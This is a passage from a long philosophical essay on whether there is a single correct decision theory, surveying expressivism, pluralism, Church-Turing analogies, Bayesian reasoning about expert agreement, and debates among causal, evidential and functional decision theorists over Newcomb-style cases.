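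Researchers can work on these questions without expecting to find a correct theory. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Abram Demski wrote that he didn't think a true rationality, a true decision theory or even a true notion of intelligence existed in the world. Accepting this still left him confused about the things people use those words to describe, so he worked on the foundations of agency. He thought work on AI safety was fairly hopeless while people remained so confused. This fits his comparison of a theory of agency with the theory of evolution.

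### Disagreeing about what to do

Gibbard offers an explanation of what is left to argue about once everyone agrees on the facts and on the meanings of "if". In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), he calls his view a form of expressivism. According to expressivists, someone who makes a normative claim expresses a state of mind other than an ordinary belief about how things are. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he held that to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he described the state of mind as something like having a plan.

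He gives an example about belief. Our evidence warrants believing in natural selection, but David Hume, who died long before Darwin published, had no such evidence. Someone who says this expresses a plan to believe in natural selection if she has our evidence, and not to believe in it if she has Hume's. She can plan for being Hume even though she will never have to carry out the plan.

This gives Gibbard an answer to Garfinkel's comparison with tennis and soccer. One person can play tennis while another plays soccer, but a one-boxer's plan covers anyone in the agent's position, including the two-boxer. For the same situation, with the same evidence and wish for money, the one-boxer plans to take one box and the two-boxer plans to take both, so nobody could carry out both plans at once.

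A plan in this sense also rules out alternatives. A shopper who takes one of twenty identical cans of soup hasn't rejected the other nineteen, so she doesn't disagree with a shopper who takes a different can. Two-boxers, however, reject one-boxing and think it would be a mistake even for someone who felt like doing it.

Expressivists have to explain what people mean when they use normative words without taking a side. Someone who is undecided about Newcomb's problem can still say, "If it is rational to take both boxes, it is rational to advise a friend to take both." She isn't expressing a plan to take both, because she doesn't have one. Gibbard answers that normative beliefs can also be restrictions on plans. The speaker has ruled out combining a plan to take both boxes with a plan to advise her friend against it. If she later decides to take both, she will have to allow the advice too,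 just as she would in an ordinary argument.

Expressivists disagree about what people are doing when they judge each other's choices. *Deciding for Others* (Ayars 2021) gives the example of a woman who finds out that her husband has cheated and concludes that she should leave him. For both Gibbard and Ayars, her conclusion is roughly a decision to leave. Suppose a friend also thinks the woman should leave. On Gibbard's view, the friend is planning to leave if she herself is ever in exactly the woman's position. On Ayars's view, the friend has decided that the woman is to leave, though the friend may have no way to make that happen.

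Gibbard denies that there are normative facts of the realist's kind, but he can still take sides about decision theory. He and Harper gave one of the standard versions of CDT. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that it goes wrong because statements about what would happen if an agent acted differently don't always match what her act would cause. An expressivist can take this objection as seriously as a realist can. She can also say that CDT is correct, meaning that she accepts its norms, but she rejects the realist's explanation of what makes it correct.

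Gibbard thinks the meaning of "good" doesn't settle which theory of goodness is right, and Garfinkel's example of the devil's offer suggests that the meaning of "should" doesn't settle which decision theory is right either. In *Decision-theoretic relativity in deontic modality*, Charlow (2018) argues that an account of what "ought" means should be neutral between decision theories. He finds that this neutrality leads to surprising and even paradoxical problems, and defends a form of expressivism to deal with them.

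The essayist's argument therefore doesn't end the debate for expressivists. They can agree that CDT is better on the first meaning and EDT on the second, and then argue about which to go by when choosing. That question seems closer to what the agent in front of the boxes wants to know.

Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism*, thinks that expressivists have solved the problem of "if" sentences and similar cases, but argues that Gibbard's view makes some normative claims less objective than they should be. Suppose a one-boxer has a complete and coherent set of plans. A two-boxer who follows Gibbard can call her mistaken, but he expresses his own plans in doing so, and she can call him mistaken in the same way. Nothing beyond the two sets of plans makes either of them right. Some people might accept this about Newcomb's problem but find it hard to accept about whether suffering matters.

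### Three jobs for one theory

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that decision theory has one job, to identify the rational choice. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a book that Lara Buchak (2009) reviewed under the same title, José Luis Bermúdez argues that people want it to do three. They use it to work out what to do, to assess whether someone has chosen well, and to explain or predict what people choose. The mathematical core of the theory consists of utilities, probabilities and some axioms, and using it requires answers to some further questions. Bermúdez argues that no set of answers lets the theory do all three jobs.

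One question is what utility measures. If it only measures preference, and a person's preferences are whatever she chooses, then saying that she preferred tea doesn't explain why she ordered it, and the theory puts hardly any limits on what she should choose in a situation she has never faced. If utility instead measures how good the outcomes really are, we could use it to assess her choices in new situations. But she couldn't use it to make those choices, and it wouldn't explain them, because she has to rely on her own beliefs about what is good.

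Another question is when two descriptions refer to the same outcome. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a 1/3 chance of saving everyone and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. But most preferred to gamble when the same options were described as 400 people dying for certain or a 2/3 chance that all 600 would die. We should probably treat "200 are saved" and "400 die" as one outcome if we want to assess these people, but we have to treat them as two if we want to explain why they switched.

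The last question is how a person's past and future preferences bear on what she should do now. Buchak's example is someone who doesn't want to drink but knows she will want to once she is in a bar. She would most like to go and not drink. She could predict her weakness and stay at home, or she could go and stick to her decision. Bermúdez thinks it makes sense to judge her as a single person over time, who ought to keep to her decisions. But this doesn't help her at the bar, because if she then wants to honour her earlier decision, she is just acting on her present preferences, and if she doesn't, it is hard to see what would move her to honour it.

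Bermúdez then argues that the jobs can't be separated. He says we ought to bring our preferences into line with the axioms only because we use our preferences to deliberate, so a theory can be used to assess choices only if it can also guide them. He makes a similar argument about explanation. Since no version of decision theory can do all three jobs, he concludes that none can do any of them, and that the subject is in crisis.

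Buchak is mostly convinced that no version of decision theory can do all three jobs, but she doubts that the jobs are inseparable. One of her examples is Frederic Schick's theory, which takes into account how a person sees an outcome. A surgeon operating on a murderer may care about "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives" to different degrees, though they are the same event. Bermúdez says that this theory can guide the surgeon's choices but can't assess them, which would be impossible if the jobs were inseparable.

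Buchak thinks the more likely mistake is the claim that a theory can assess only what it can guide. For example, we can criticize someone for overlooking an option even if no theory could have told them to look for it. Buchak also considers a more modest kind of assessment that covers only what people do with the information they have. On that view, overlooking an option wouldn't be irrational in the decision theorist's sense, though it might be some other kind of failing.

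If Buchak is right, there could be separate theories for guiding, assessing and explaining choices. A realist could accept this by saying that her claim was only about assessment. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both still have to answer Bermúdez's questions, and the answers wouldn't determine how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

### Several standards of good reasoning

A more ambitious pluralist would deny that even assessment has one correct standard. Stephen Stich argued for something like this in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), which is about reasoning in general. Philosophers often test theories of good reasoning against their own sense of which beliefs are justified. Stich thought people in other cultures might have a different sense of this, and that most of us, once we realized it, would see no reason to care whether our reasoning met the standard we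 happened to grow up with.

Stich also doubted that we should judge ways of reasoning by how often they lead to true beliefs. He argued that there are many ways to match states of the brain with states of the world, and that truth depends on just one of them, which we have no special reason to prefer. True beliefs also aren't always useful. One of his examples is a man who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. He would have been better off thinking that it left an hour later.

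Stich proposed that we judge ways of reasoning by how well they help people get what they value. People differ in their values, abilities and surroundings, so a good way of reasoning for one person may be a bad one for another. This is plausible as a claim about procedures. But "Choose whatever best helps you get what you value" sounds like a single criterion, and causal and evidential decision theorists could both accept it. They would still disagree about whether taking one box meets it.

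The economist Itzhak Gilboa lets people judge whether their own behaviour is rational. In *Questions in Decision Theory* (2010), he calls behaviour rational for someone if she wouldn't want to change it after hearing an analysis of it. Her choice fails this test if a theoretical argument would make her regret it. Regret at learning that she has lost a bet doesn't count, because it comes from new information about the world.

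Gilboa accepts that his definition has odd results. Suppose two people make choices that violate one of the axioms behind expected utility, and a decision theorist explains the axiom to them. One understands it and wants to change her answers, while the other doesn't follow the explanation. By Gilboa's definition, the first person was irrational and the second was rational. He thinks the definition is still useful because it helps theorists decide what to do when people don't behave as the theory prescribes. The theory is worth teaching if people change their minds once they understand it, but needs to change if they understand it and are unmoved.

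He and his colleagues later distinguished two kinds of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if one could convince any reasonable person that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody could convince the person who made it that it is wrong. Two-boxing was probably subjectively rational for Lewis, who understood the case for one-boxing and wasn't persuaded by it. One-boxing is subjectively rational for many people who understand Lewis's arguments. Unless somebody finds an argument that persuades one side, neither choice is objectively rational.

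Gilboa also expects economists to need different theories for different purposes. A theory with many adjustable quantities may be useful to an economist proving general results, but a doctor using it to help a patient choose a treatment would have to estimate every quantity. He thinks that experiments should settle even which axioms are the most basic, and that the answer might vary with education, profession or culture.

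## How decision theory research could count as evidence

Gilboa wants decision theorists to learn from how people choose. Wei Dai thought we could also learn from how well decision theorists' research goes. In a 2019 essay about why he studies decision theory, he wrote that one purpose of the research was to learn about the nature of rationality, including whether realism about rationality is true. He also hoped to learn about philosophy itself, in particular whether people can make real progress in decision theory and, if so, what kind of thinking they use to do it.

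If there is something definite to discover about rationality, people who look for it carefully for long enough should probably show signs of finding it. Dai had other purposes for the research, such as making progress on puzzles about free will and understanding how flawed decision procedures could make AI systems unsafe. The research could fail at those and still be evidence about realism.

### Why decision theory might be a good test

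Dai compared decision theory with another philosophical problem that interests him, that of how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or a bad experience. Decision theory seemed to him more tractable and less likely to end in rival camps arguing back and forth, because a decision theory has to solve many problems at once, which makes clear progress easier to recognize.

Anyone can produce a one-boxing theory by adding an exception to CDT for agents who face Newcomb's predictor. But an agent who follows the amended theory will still defect against her copy in a prisoner's dilemma and refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. A single principle that handled all three cases, without giving silly advice about exams or smoking, would be much more impressive than three exceptions.

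Decision theory research can count as evidence only if people agree about which cases are problems. Lewis thought that defecting against a copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma was rational, so he wouldn't have given a theory any credit for recommending cooperation.

Dai doubted that people would settle decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future. Nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and any proposed definition might itself be flawed. Researchers can keep looking for flaws, but they can't rule out having missed one. Dai had earlier given Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that starts by giving more weight to simpler hypotheses, as examples of ideas that once looked very good but turned out to be incomplete or not quite right. He didn't know how anyone could become confident that a new idea of the same sort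 was final.

These doubts don't invalidate the test, because a field can make visible progress without ever finishing. Dai conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years might count against his view that decision theory is tractable.

One reader objected that many other kinds of research could serve the same purposes. For example, the reader said, we could also learn something about good reasoning by thinking about what went wrong in the replication crisis, in which scientists repeated published experiments and often failed to get the same results. Dai replied that he had only wanted to explain why decision theory still interested him when he wasn't optimistic about solving it, not to rank it above other research. He hadn't considered the alternatives before he started, though he had since begun to work on some of the questions directly.

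The reader's point also affects how to interpret success in decision theory. Decision theory is one subject, and Dai likes it partly because it is unusually tractable, so success might show only that choice is tidier than the rest of rational thought. Work on the replication crisis would be a better test of whether there is one correct standard of belief.

Another reader thought Dai wouldn't get far until he stopped using the word "true" and asked what was useful instead. That approach might suit a structural realist, but normative realists don't treat usefulness as the test.

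### How mathematicians defined computation

The theory of computation is a good example of what success could look like. In the early 1930s, mathematicians could recognize a mechanical method. Long multiplication is mechanical because a person with pencil and paper can reach the answer in a finite number of steps by following a finite list of exact instructions, without any insight. But "insight" isn't a precise word, so nobody could prove that a problem had no mechanical solution.

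By 1936 they had three precise definitions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes. Turing's was based on what a simple imaginary machine could calculate. Alonzo Church and his colleagues had defined the "lambda-definable" functions, whose values can be found by a certain kind of repeated substitution. Gödel and others had developed the recursive functions, which are roughly those built from very simple functions by a few fixed rules.

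Although the definitions look nothing alike, Church and Stephen Kleene proved that the lambda-definable functions are exactly the recursive functions. Turing learned of Church's proposal while preparing his own paper, and quickly proved that his machines can compute exactly the same functions.

Nobody can prove that these are all the functions people can calculate mechanically, because the everyday idea of a mechanical method isn't precise enough. The wiki entry *Church-Turing thesis* calls the claim inductive and says people often take the equivalence of Church's and Turing's definitions as evidence for it. The logician Emil Post complained at the time that Church had presented the claim as a definition. Post considered it a working hypothesis and thought calling it a definition would blind people to "the need of its continual verification".

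Gödel's change of mind is further evidence. According to a 1935 letter from Church, Gödel found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory. He seems to have accepted the idea only after seeing Turing's version, which was based on what a human clerk does when calculating. He later called the resulting definition "both correct and unique".

Church and Turing worked partly within a common tradition, since both were trying to solve a problem that the mathematician David Hilbert had made famous. A shared education can explain why two people like the same definition, but it can't make two different definitions describe the same functions. The proofs that their definitions do so are therefore better evidence than agreement on a single definition would have been.

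The equivalent in decision theory would be several theories, built from different starting points, that provably recommend the same option in every case. CDT and EDT can't be two of them, because they recommend different options in Newcomb's problem. Even theories that always made the same recommendations might give different reasons for them, just as Turing's definition of computability mentions machines and Church's doesn't. There would then be one correct set of verdicts, but philosophers could still disagree about the reasons for them.

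Decision theorists also have a harder job than Turing did. Mathematicians already agreed on many clear examples of mechanical methods and could check a definition against them. Decision theorists agree that the student should study for her exam, but all the main theories imply that she should. People disagree about the cases that would separate the theories.

### What to expect if each claim is true

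If structural realism is true, researchers should find that a few principles handle cases they weren't designed for. For example, a principle invented for Newcomb's problem might later turn out to solve a puzzle about bargaining. If every new case needed its own exception, so that the theory grew as fast as the list of cases, that would count against structural realism. A proof that any adequate theory must be extremely long would be stronger evidence against it.

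What counts as success also depends on what people want to do with the theory. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Demski distinguishes between being able to build agents from the ground up and being able to predict roughly what an arbitrary AI system will do. He expects the ability to build agents to help with prediction, though the predictions might not be very precise. But even if someone had a simple theory of how to build one kind of rational agent, human minds could still be as messy as Ngo thought they were in 2018.

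If uniqueness is true, each rival to the correct theory should either have faults that people can find or turn out to be the same theory in different words. Uniqueness would be less likely if researchers proved that no theory can meet all the conditions they had hoped for, and found several theories that each met most of them, with no reason to prefer one.

In a comment on *Realism and Rationality*, ESRogs used voting as an example of this. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of conditions that all look reasonable. Some voting systems are still better than others, but people may have to give up on finding the single correct one.

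ESRogs also pointed out that what seems to be one concept can turn out to be two. "North" can mean toward the magnetic pole or toward the geographic pole, and in Greenland these directions differ. In space there is no north at all. Similarly, there might be one good theory of which act to choose now and another of which plan to have adopted beforehand, with no further fact about which is the theory of rationality.

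If convergence is true, able people who start with different views should come to agree as they learn more. Ideally we would compare civilizations that had never been in contact, but we only have one. We can still ask whether people who study decision theory tend to move in the same direction, whatever they believed at first. If they understood each other's arguments and still kept their original views, that would count against convergence.

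Dai's reason to hope for some convergence was a guess that people's ways of doing philosophy might already be good enough to improve themselves until they were right. He thought people's existing ways of making decisions clearly wouldn't lead them to the correct decision theory by themselves. But if his guess is right, people with bad decision theories could still reach a good one through philosophical argument.

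Normative realism is the hardest to test, because it could be true even if nobody could detect the normative facts and decision theorists argued forever. But most realists think people can detect at least some of these facts, so they should expect careful judgments to agree more often than upbringing, training and natural selection alone would explain. If the judgments don't, realists have less reason to think people can detect the facts.

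Finding a good theory wouldn't establish normative realism either. Weatherson argues in *The End of Decision Theory* that decision theory describes how a certain kind of idealized decider in fact decides. He thinks the theory is useful because this idealization, like many others, helps explain what happens in the real world. He doesn't think people should imitate ideal deciders, because much of what those deciders do makes sense only because they are different from us. For example, a hungry person with a train to catch has a reason to stop reading a menu early that someone who could compare a thousand dishes instantly would not have.

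### How much agreement is worth

If decision theorists came to agree on one theory, this should make someone more confident that exactly one theory is correct. How much more depends on how likely they were to agree even if there were no single correct theory, as an example with illustrative numbers shows.

An observer starts out 50% confident that there is one correct theory. She thinks decision theorists have a 60% chance of agreeing if there is one and a 10% chance if there isn't. Then they agree. By Bayes' rule, her new credence should be

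(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%.

She then finds out that most of them had the same few teachers, and that students who found the favoured theory implausible usually switched to another subject. She decides that they would have had a 40% chance of agreeing even if there were no correct theory. Her credence should now be

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%.

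The decision theorists agree just as much as before, but now she has another explanation for their agreement. In the first calculation, agreement was six times as likely if there was one correct theory as if there wasn't. In the second, it was only one and a half times as likely. Agreement among ten people who had never met or read the same books could therefore be better evidence than agreement among a hundred who trained in the same department.

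Her conclusion also depends on her starting confidence. A sceptic who started at 10% and accepted the first set of numbers would end up at 40%. He and the observer could agree about the strength of the evidence and still disagree about whether there is probably one correct theory.

The example uses Bayes' rule, but it doesn't depend on there being a single correct standard of belief, which is one of the claims in question. Someone who thinks there are several good ways to form beliefs can still accept that agreement is weaker evidence when people would probably have agreed anyway.

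### What outcomes can't settle

Scientists often test rival theories by finding a case where the theories imply different results and seeing what happens. This won't work for CDT and EDT, because their defenders already make the same predictions about winnings in Newcomb's problem. Garfinkel adds in *Realism and Rationality* that the defenders agree about what would happen if someone gave an agent a particular algorithm, and about what we could infer from someone's choice to give it that algorithm. In his view, what an agent should do is a separate question that "floats above" the questions about behaviour and outcomes.

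Garfinkel thought there was less than a 10% chance that research into which decision theory is correct would help prevent large accidents with AI, because engineers need to know which designs cause disasters, and he didn't see how they could derive an "is" from an "ought". Dai argues in the other direction, from how research turns out to whether there are facts about what one ought to do. The research can be evidence for such facts without establishing any particular "ought", as long as its results are more likely if the facts exist than if they don't.

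Watching agents choose won't provide such results, so they have to come from the research itself. Some will be theorems. A proof that two theories always recommend the same option is sound regardless of anyone's intuitions, and so is a proof that everyone who satisfies certain axioms maximizes expected utility. But a person who dislikes the second conclusion can reject one of the axioms. Impossibility results leave people with a similar choice, because they show that we can't satisfy every condition we wanted but don't show which one to give up.

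People make these choices using their considered judgments, meaning what they think about a principle or case after understanding it and hearing the arguments. Gödel's judgment about computation carried weight because he was an expert who had rejected one proposal and then found another convincing. Judgments about Newcomb's problem are weaker evidence if Street is right that evolution did not select our normative intuitions for accuracy. They would carry more weight if a theorist who had defended two-boxing for years gave it up because of a new argument, and many others did the same.

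The pattern of agreement can also help show where people's judgments come from. Suppose computer scientists mostly took one box and philosophers mostly took two. The simplest explanation might be that each group picked up its answer from its teachers. If both groups were equally divided at first and later came to favour the same answer, training would be a less convincing explanation, unless the groups had started reading the same books.

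### Why failing to find a theory is weaker evidence

Around 1903 the philosopher Charles Peirce tried and failed to find a mechanical method for settling questions in a system equivalent to a large part of modern logic. In 1928 Hilbert and his colleague Wilhelm Ackermann called the search for such a method the main problem of mathematical logic, and wrote that they expected one to exist. The earlier failures gave little reason for doubt, since the method might have been hard to find. In 1936 Church and Turing independently showed that no such method exists. Hilbert and Ackermann cut their optimistic sentence from the 1938 edition of their book.

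Church and Turing had to define a mechanical method precisely before they could prove that, contrary to Hilbert's hopes, none could solve the decision problem. This negative result was a major success for the theory of computation. An impossibility proof in decision theory could likewise count against uniqueness while supporting structural realism, if it showed that rational choice follows principles precise enough to be used in proofs.

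Without a proof, how much a failure matters depends on how likely success was. In the first calculation above, decision theorists had a 60% chance of agreeing if there was one correct theory. If they never agreed, the observer's credence should fall from 50% to about 31%. That is a substantial drop, though agreement would have raised her credence by more.

Over a shorter period, the difference is much larger. Suppose the chance that decision theorists will agree within the next ten years is 10% if there is one correct theory and 1% if there isn't. If they agree, her credence should rise from 50% to about 91%. If they don't, it should fall only to about 48%, because she expected them to fail either way. With numbers like these, the slow progress that Dai conceded should make little difference to anyone's view of realism.

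Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single one. If every decade offered the same chances, independently of the others, a century without agreement would lower her credence to about 28%. But the decades probably aren't independent. If decision theorists lack some piece of mathematics in one decade, they may well still lack it in the next, so ten failures can have a single cause unrelated to whether a correct theory exists.

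## Whether decision theories can be compared by how well agents do

Decision theorists might agree sooner if they had a neutral way to compare their theories. An obvious way is to see how well agents do when they follow each theory. If the followers of one theory did at least as well as everyone else in every reasonable test, someone who believes in uniqueness could cite the results instead of her intuitions.

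In Newcomb's problem, where both sides already agree about the winnings, they disagree about whether the winnings show who chose well.

### The argument from riches

In 1981 Lewis reported that one-boxers asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, considers two ways to turn the taunt into an argument. The first starts from the claim that a choice is rational only if it has the highest expected return. Expected return is calculated here the way EDT calculates it, so the argument assumes that EDT is right. The second argument is better. Followers of EDT end up richer on average than followers of CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose more rationally.

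Wells thinks there is a better explanation, which he illustrates with a case called Bluecomb. The day before the agent chooses, an observer looks at her and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if her eyes seem blue, without forecasting her choice. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue nearly always leaves with $1,000,000 and Green with $1,000. Taking both boxes would have given Blue another $1,000 each month, so Blue isn't choosing well. Blue is rich because the observer gives better opportunities to people with blue eyes.

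Suppose Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the opaque box for anyone with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Wells says one-boxers are rich for the same reason as Blue. Gibbard and Harper gave an early version of this reply, and many causal decision theorists still rely on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think choices differ from eye colour in an important way. Green can't get a full box by deciding anything, but an agent can get one from Newcomb's predictor just by predictably taking one box. In their view, the predictor punishes two-boxers, not rational agents. A causal decision theorist will answer that when the agent chooses, the forecast is as far beyond her control as her eye colour. This returns the two sides to their disagreement about "if".

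Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, gives another argument against the causal reply. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to make a man choose a certain option if he is about to choose anything else, but the man chooses it without interference. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that he had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also excuse two-boxers on the grounds that they never had the opportunity to win more than a thousand.

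Two-boxers could also measure success differently. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a fictional two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not having it. By this measure, two-boxers do better than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, because only they create the extra $1,000.

### A case in which followers of EDT end up poorer

Wells thinks that if two agents have the same opportunities and one keeps ending up richer, this is a sign that she chooses better. He designed a case in which he thinks this comparison counts against EDT.

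A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 check in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The agent has to take the box, but she can either pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. So far, paying would be silly. Next, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay, and sets a light:

- If the box holds the check and the forecast is that she won't pay, the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and the forecast is that she will pay, the light is off.
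- Otherwise, the predictor tosses another fair coin to set the light.

She can look at the light for free before she decides about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Suppose Eva follows EDT and the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, the predictor must have forecast this. The light would then be on whenever the box held the check and half the time when it held the invoice, so the check is twice as likely as the invoice. Taking the box for free is therefore worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667. If the light is on and she pays, the box must hold the check. Similar reasoning gives the figures for when the light is off.

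| | Eva pays $3,000 for the box | Eva takes the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Eva will pay for the box whatever the light shows. Before looking, she can foresee this and wishes she wouldn't pay. Half the boxes hold checks, so her average return from paying for the box is 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000. If she pays the fee instead, she won't see the light and will take the box for free, for an average return of 0.5 × $4,000 − 0.5 × $6,000 = −$1,000. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, even though looking is free.

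Casey follows CDT. She knows that paying can't change what is in the box, so she takes it for free whatever the light shows, and averages $1,000. If they both play once a month, Eva falls behind by an average of $2,000 a month. The first coin determines what is in each box before the predictor does anything, so Casey doesn't get better boxes. Wells concludes that Casey is richer because she chooses better. Lewis had looked for a case in which followers of CDT could make the same taunt, and thought there wasn't one.

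A defender of EDT might say that Eva does worse only because she can't bind herself in advance to look at the light and then take the box for free. Wells answers that Casey can't bind herself either, so this can't explain why Casey does better. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* argues that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which his claim is true. It argues that his example could be any of four problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each.

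Even if Wells is right, his case is evidence only against EDT. A follower of FDT who chooses a policy would also take the box for free, because no policy she could choose affects the first coin.

Followers of FDT would have the advantage in another of Wells's cases, which is Newcomb's problem except that the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee not to look. If the predictor is 90% reliable, a follower of EDT will pay up to $799,000 not to look, because she knows that if she looks she will take both boxes, whatever she sees. A follower of CDT looks and takes both. Someone who looks and then takes only the opaque box does better on average than either, since she usually finds $1 million in it and pays no fee. Wells calls that choice insane, but Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should leave the $1,000 even when she can see that both boxes are full.

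### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every situation. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone except followers of FDT, or exclude the followers of any other theory instead. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 critique, imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader replied that someone could invent such a world for any theory, which is why FDT's defenders call these problems unfair.

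They claim instead that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the payoff doesn't depend on why an agent takes one box. They couldn't think of a seemingly fair problem in which FDT loses.

In one of their examples, a blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish the secret unless the agent sends her $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay, because once the program is running, paying costs them less than refusing, and so she blackmails them. Followers of FDT refuse to pay, so she usually leaves them alone.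 If 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay, refusing costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, while paying costs $1,000. If she made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, followers of FDT would pay too.

In another example, Death is coming for the agent tomorrow and has perfectly forecast whether she will be in Damascus or Aleppo. For $1, she can buy a coin so random that even Death can't predict it, and let it choose the city. This would give her a 50% chance of living. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a follower of CDT won't buy it, because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice and so calculates as though she already had at least a 50% chance. Everyone gets the same offer, so it is harder to blame the results on unequal opportunities. Defenders of CDT have replies, for example that she should compare the random coin with whatever predictable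 method she would otherwise use to break a tie. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) also argue for FDT from cases in which they think its rivals go wrong.

However, nobody has said exactly which problems are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difficulty with a game. Fiona follows FDT, and someone who has a copy of her punishes every player who makes the same choice as the copy. Fiona always loses, though other players may win. The game seems rigged against her, but the punishment depends only on what players choose, not on which theory they follow. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result with how a follower of CDT would do against a copy of himself. But they don't know how to convert problems this way in general, or whether every problem can be converted.

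### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour, as it must in a fair problem. If it means that her behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often beat FDT, and evidential decision theorists will say this is the right standard. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. Schwarz can vaguely see a sense in which followers of FDT do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that sense is tailored to FDT.

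Schwarz also thinks that who does better in the blackmail case depends on whom we compare. Among people who have already received the blackmailer's letter, those who pay do far better. Over whole lifetimes, people who would refuse may do better because they get fewer letters. A defender of FDT replied that the situations in which followers of FDT do worse are impossible, if the predictor is perfect, or rarer than the ones in which they do better. Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he thought a better test was to compare the theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents got into them. He admitted he couldn't prove this.

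Elsewhere, Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner where he offers defenders of CDT a five-star menu and defenders of EDT a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The defenders of CDT eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT, because the two groups didn't face the same choice. His test requires that they face the same choice. It also doesn't count one of the main advantages of FDT, that its followers get into fewer bad situations.

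Schwarz describes a case in which he thinks FDT does badly by any reasonable measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If followers of FDT chose not to have children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. A follower of CDT in his position would see that he already exists, choose not to have children, and have a much better life.

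The defender objected that if everyone in the family had faced this choice, the first of them would have had no such reason to have children. This is a good reply if the father's choice is certain to match the son's. But Schwarz had in mind a case where a match is only likely, and he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in it.

### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case where he finds FDT even less plausible. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box only if she forecast that the agent would take the right one. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she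 forecast "right". The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor. If the agent follows FDT, she takes the left box and burns to death.

MacAskill thinks that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one she prefers, and that any plausible decision theory must be consistent with this.

Abram Demski replied that we should judge the agent's plan by the probabilities that held before the forecast. If she plans to take the left box, she has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning. If she plans to take the right box, she will certainly lose $100. The first plan is better unless burning is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in her favour, loses, and complains that it was a bad bet.

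But the gambler can't take back her bet, while the agent can still take the right box. Demski's calculation shows that it would be good to be someone who takes the left box. MacAskill can accept this and still say that taking the left box is irrational.

MacAskill also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares use several measures of success without distinguishing them. They sometimes compare how agents do over their lives, sometimes how agents would do on average if they faced one problem repeatedly, and sometimes how agents would do in situations they aren't in. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure is best to follow, in which case FDT isn't a rival to CDT or EDT as criteria of rational choice. The best procedure would also depend on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to follow anything else. And followers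 of CDT already think two-boxing does better by expected utility, so we can't settle the matter by asking which choice has higher expected utility.

Demski conceded that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not defining fairness exactly, though he thought it could have done so for a simple kind of one-player game. He preferred to make the argument with UDT and score each policy by its expected utility before the agent received any information. MacAskill objected that an agent who did well by this measure might eat an avocado sandwich because she used to expect to like it, even after learning that she prefers hummus. Demski answered that the policy "eat whichever I turn out to prefer" does better than "always eat avocado", even by the earlier probabilities.

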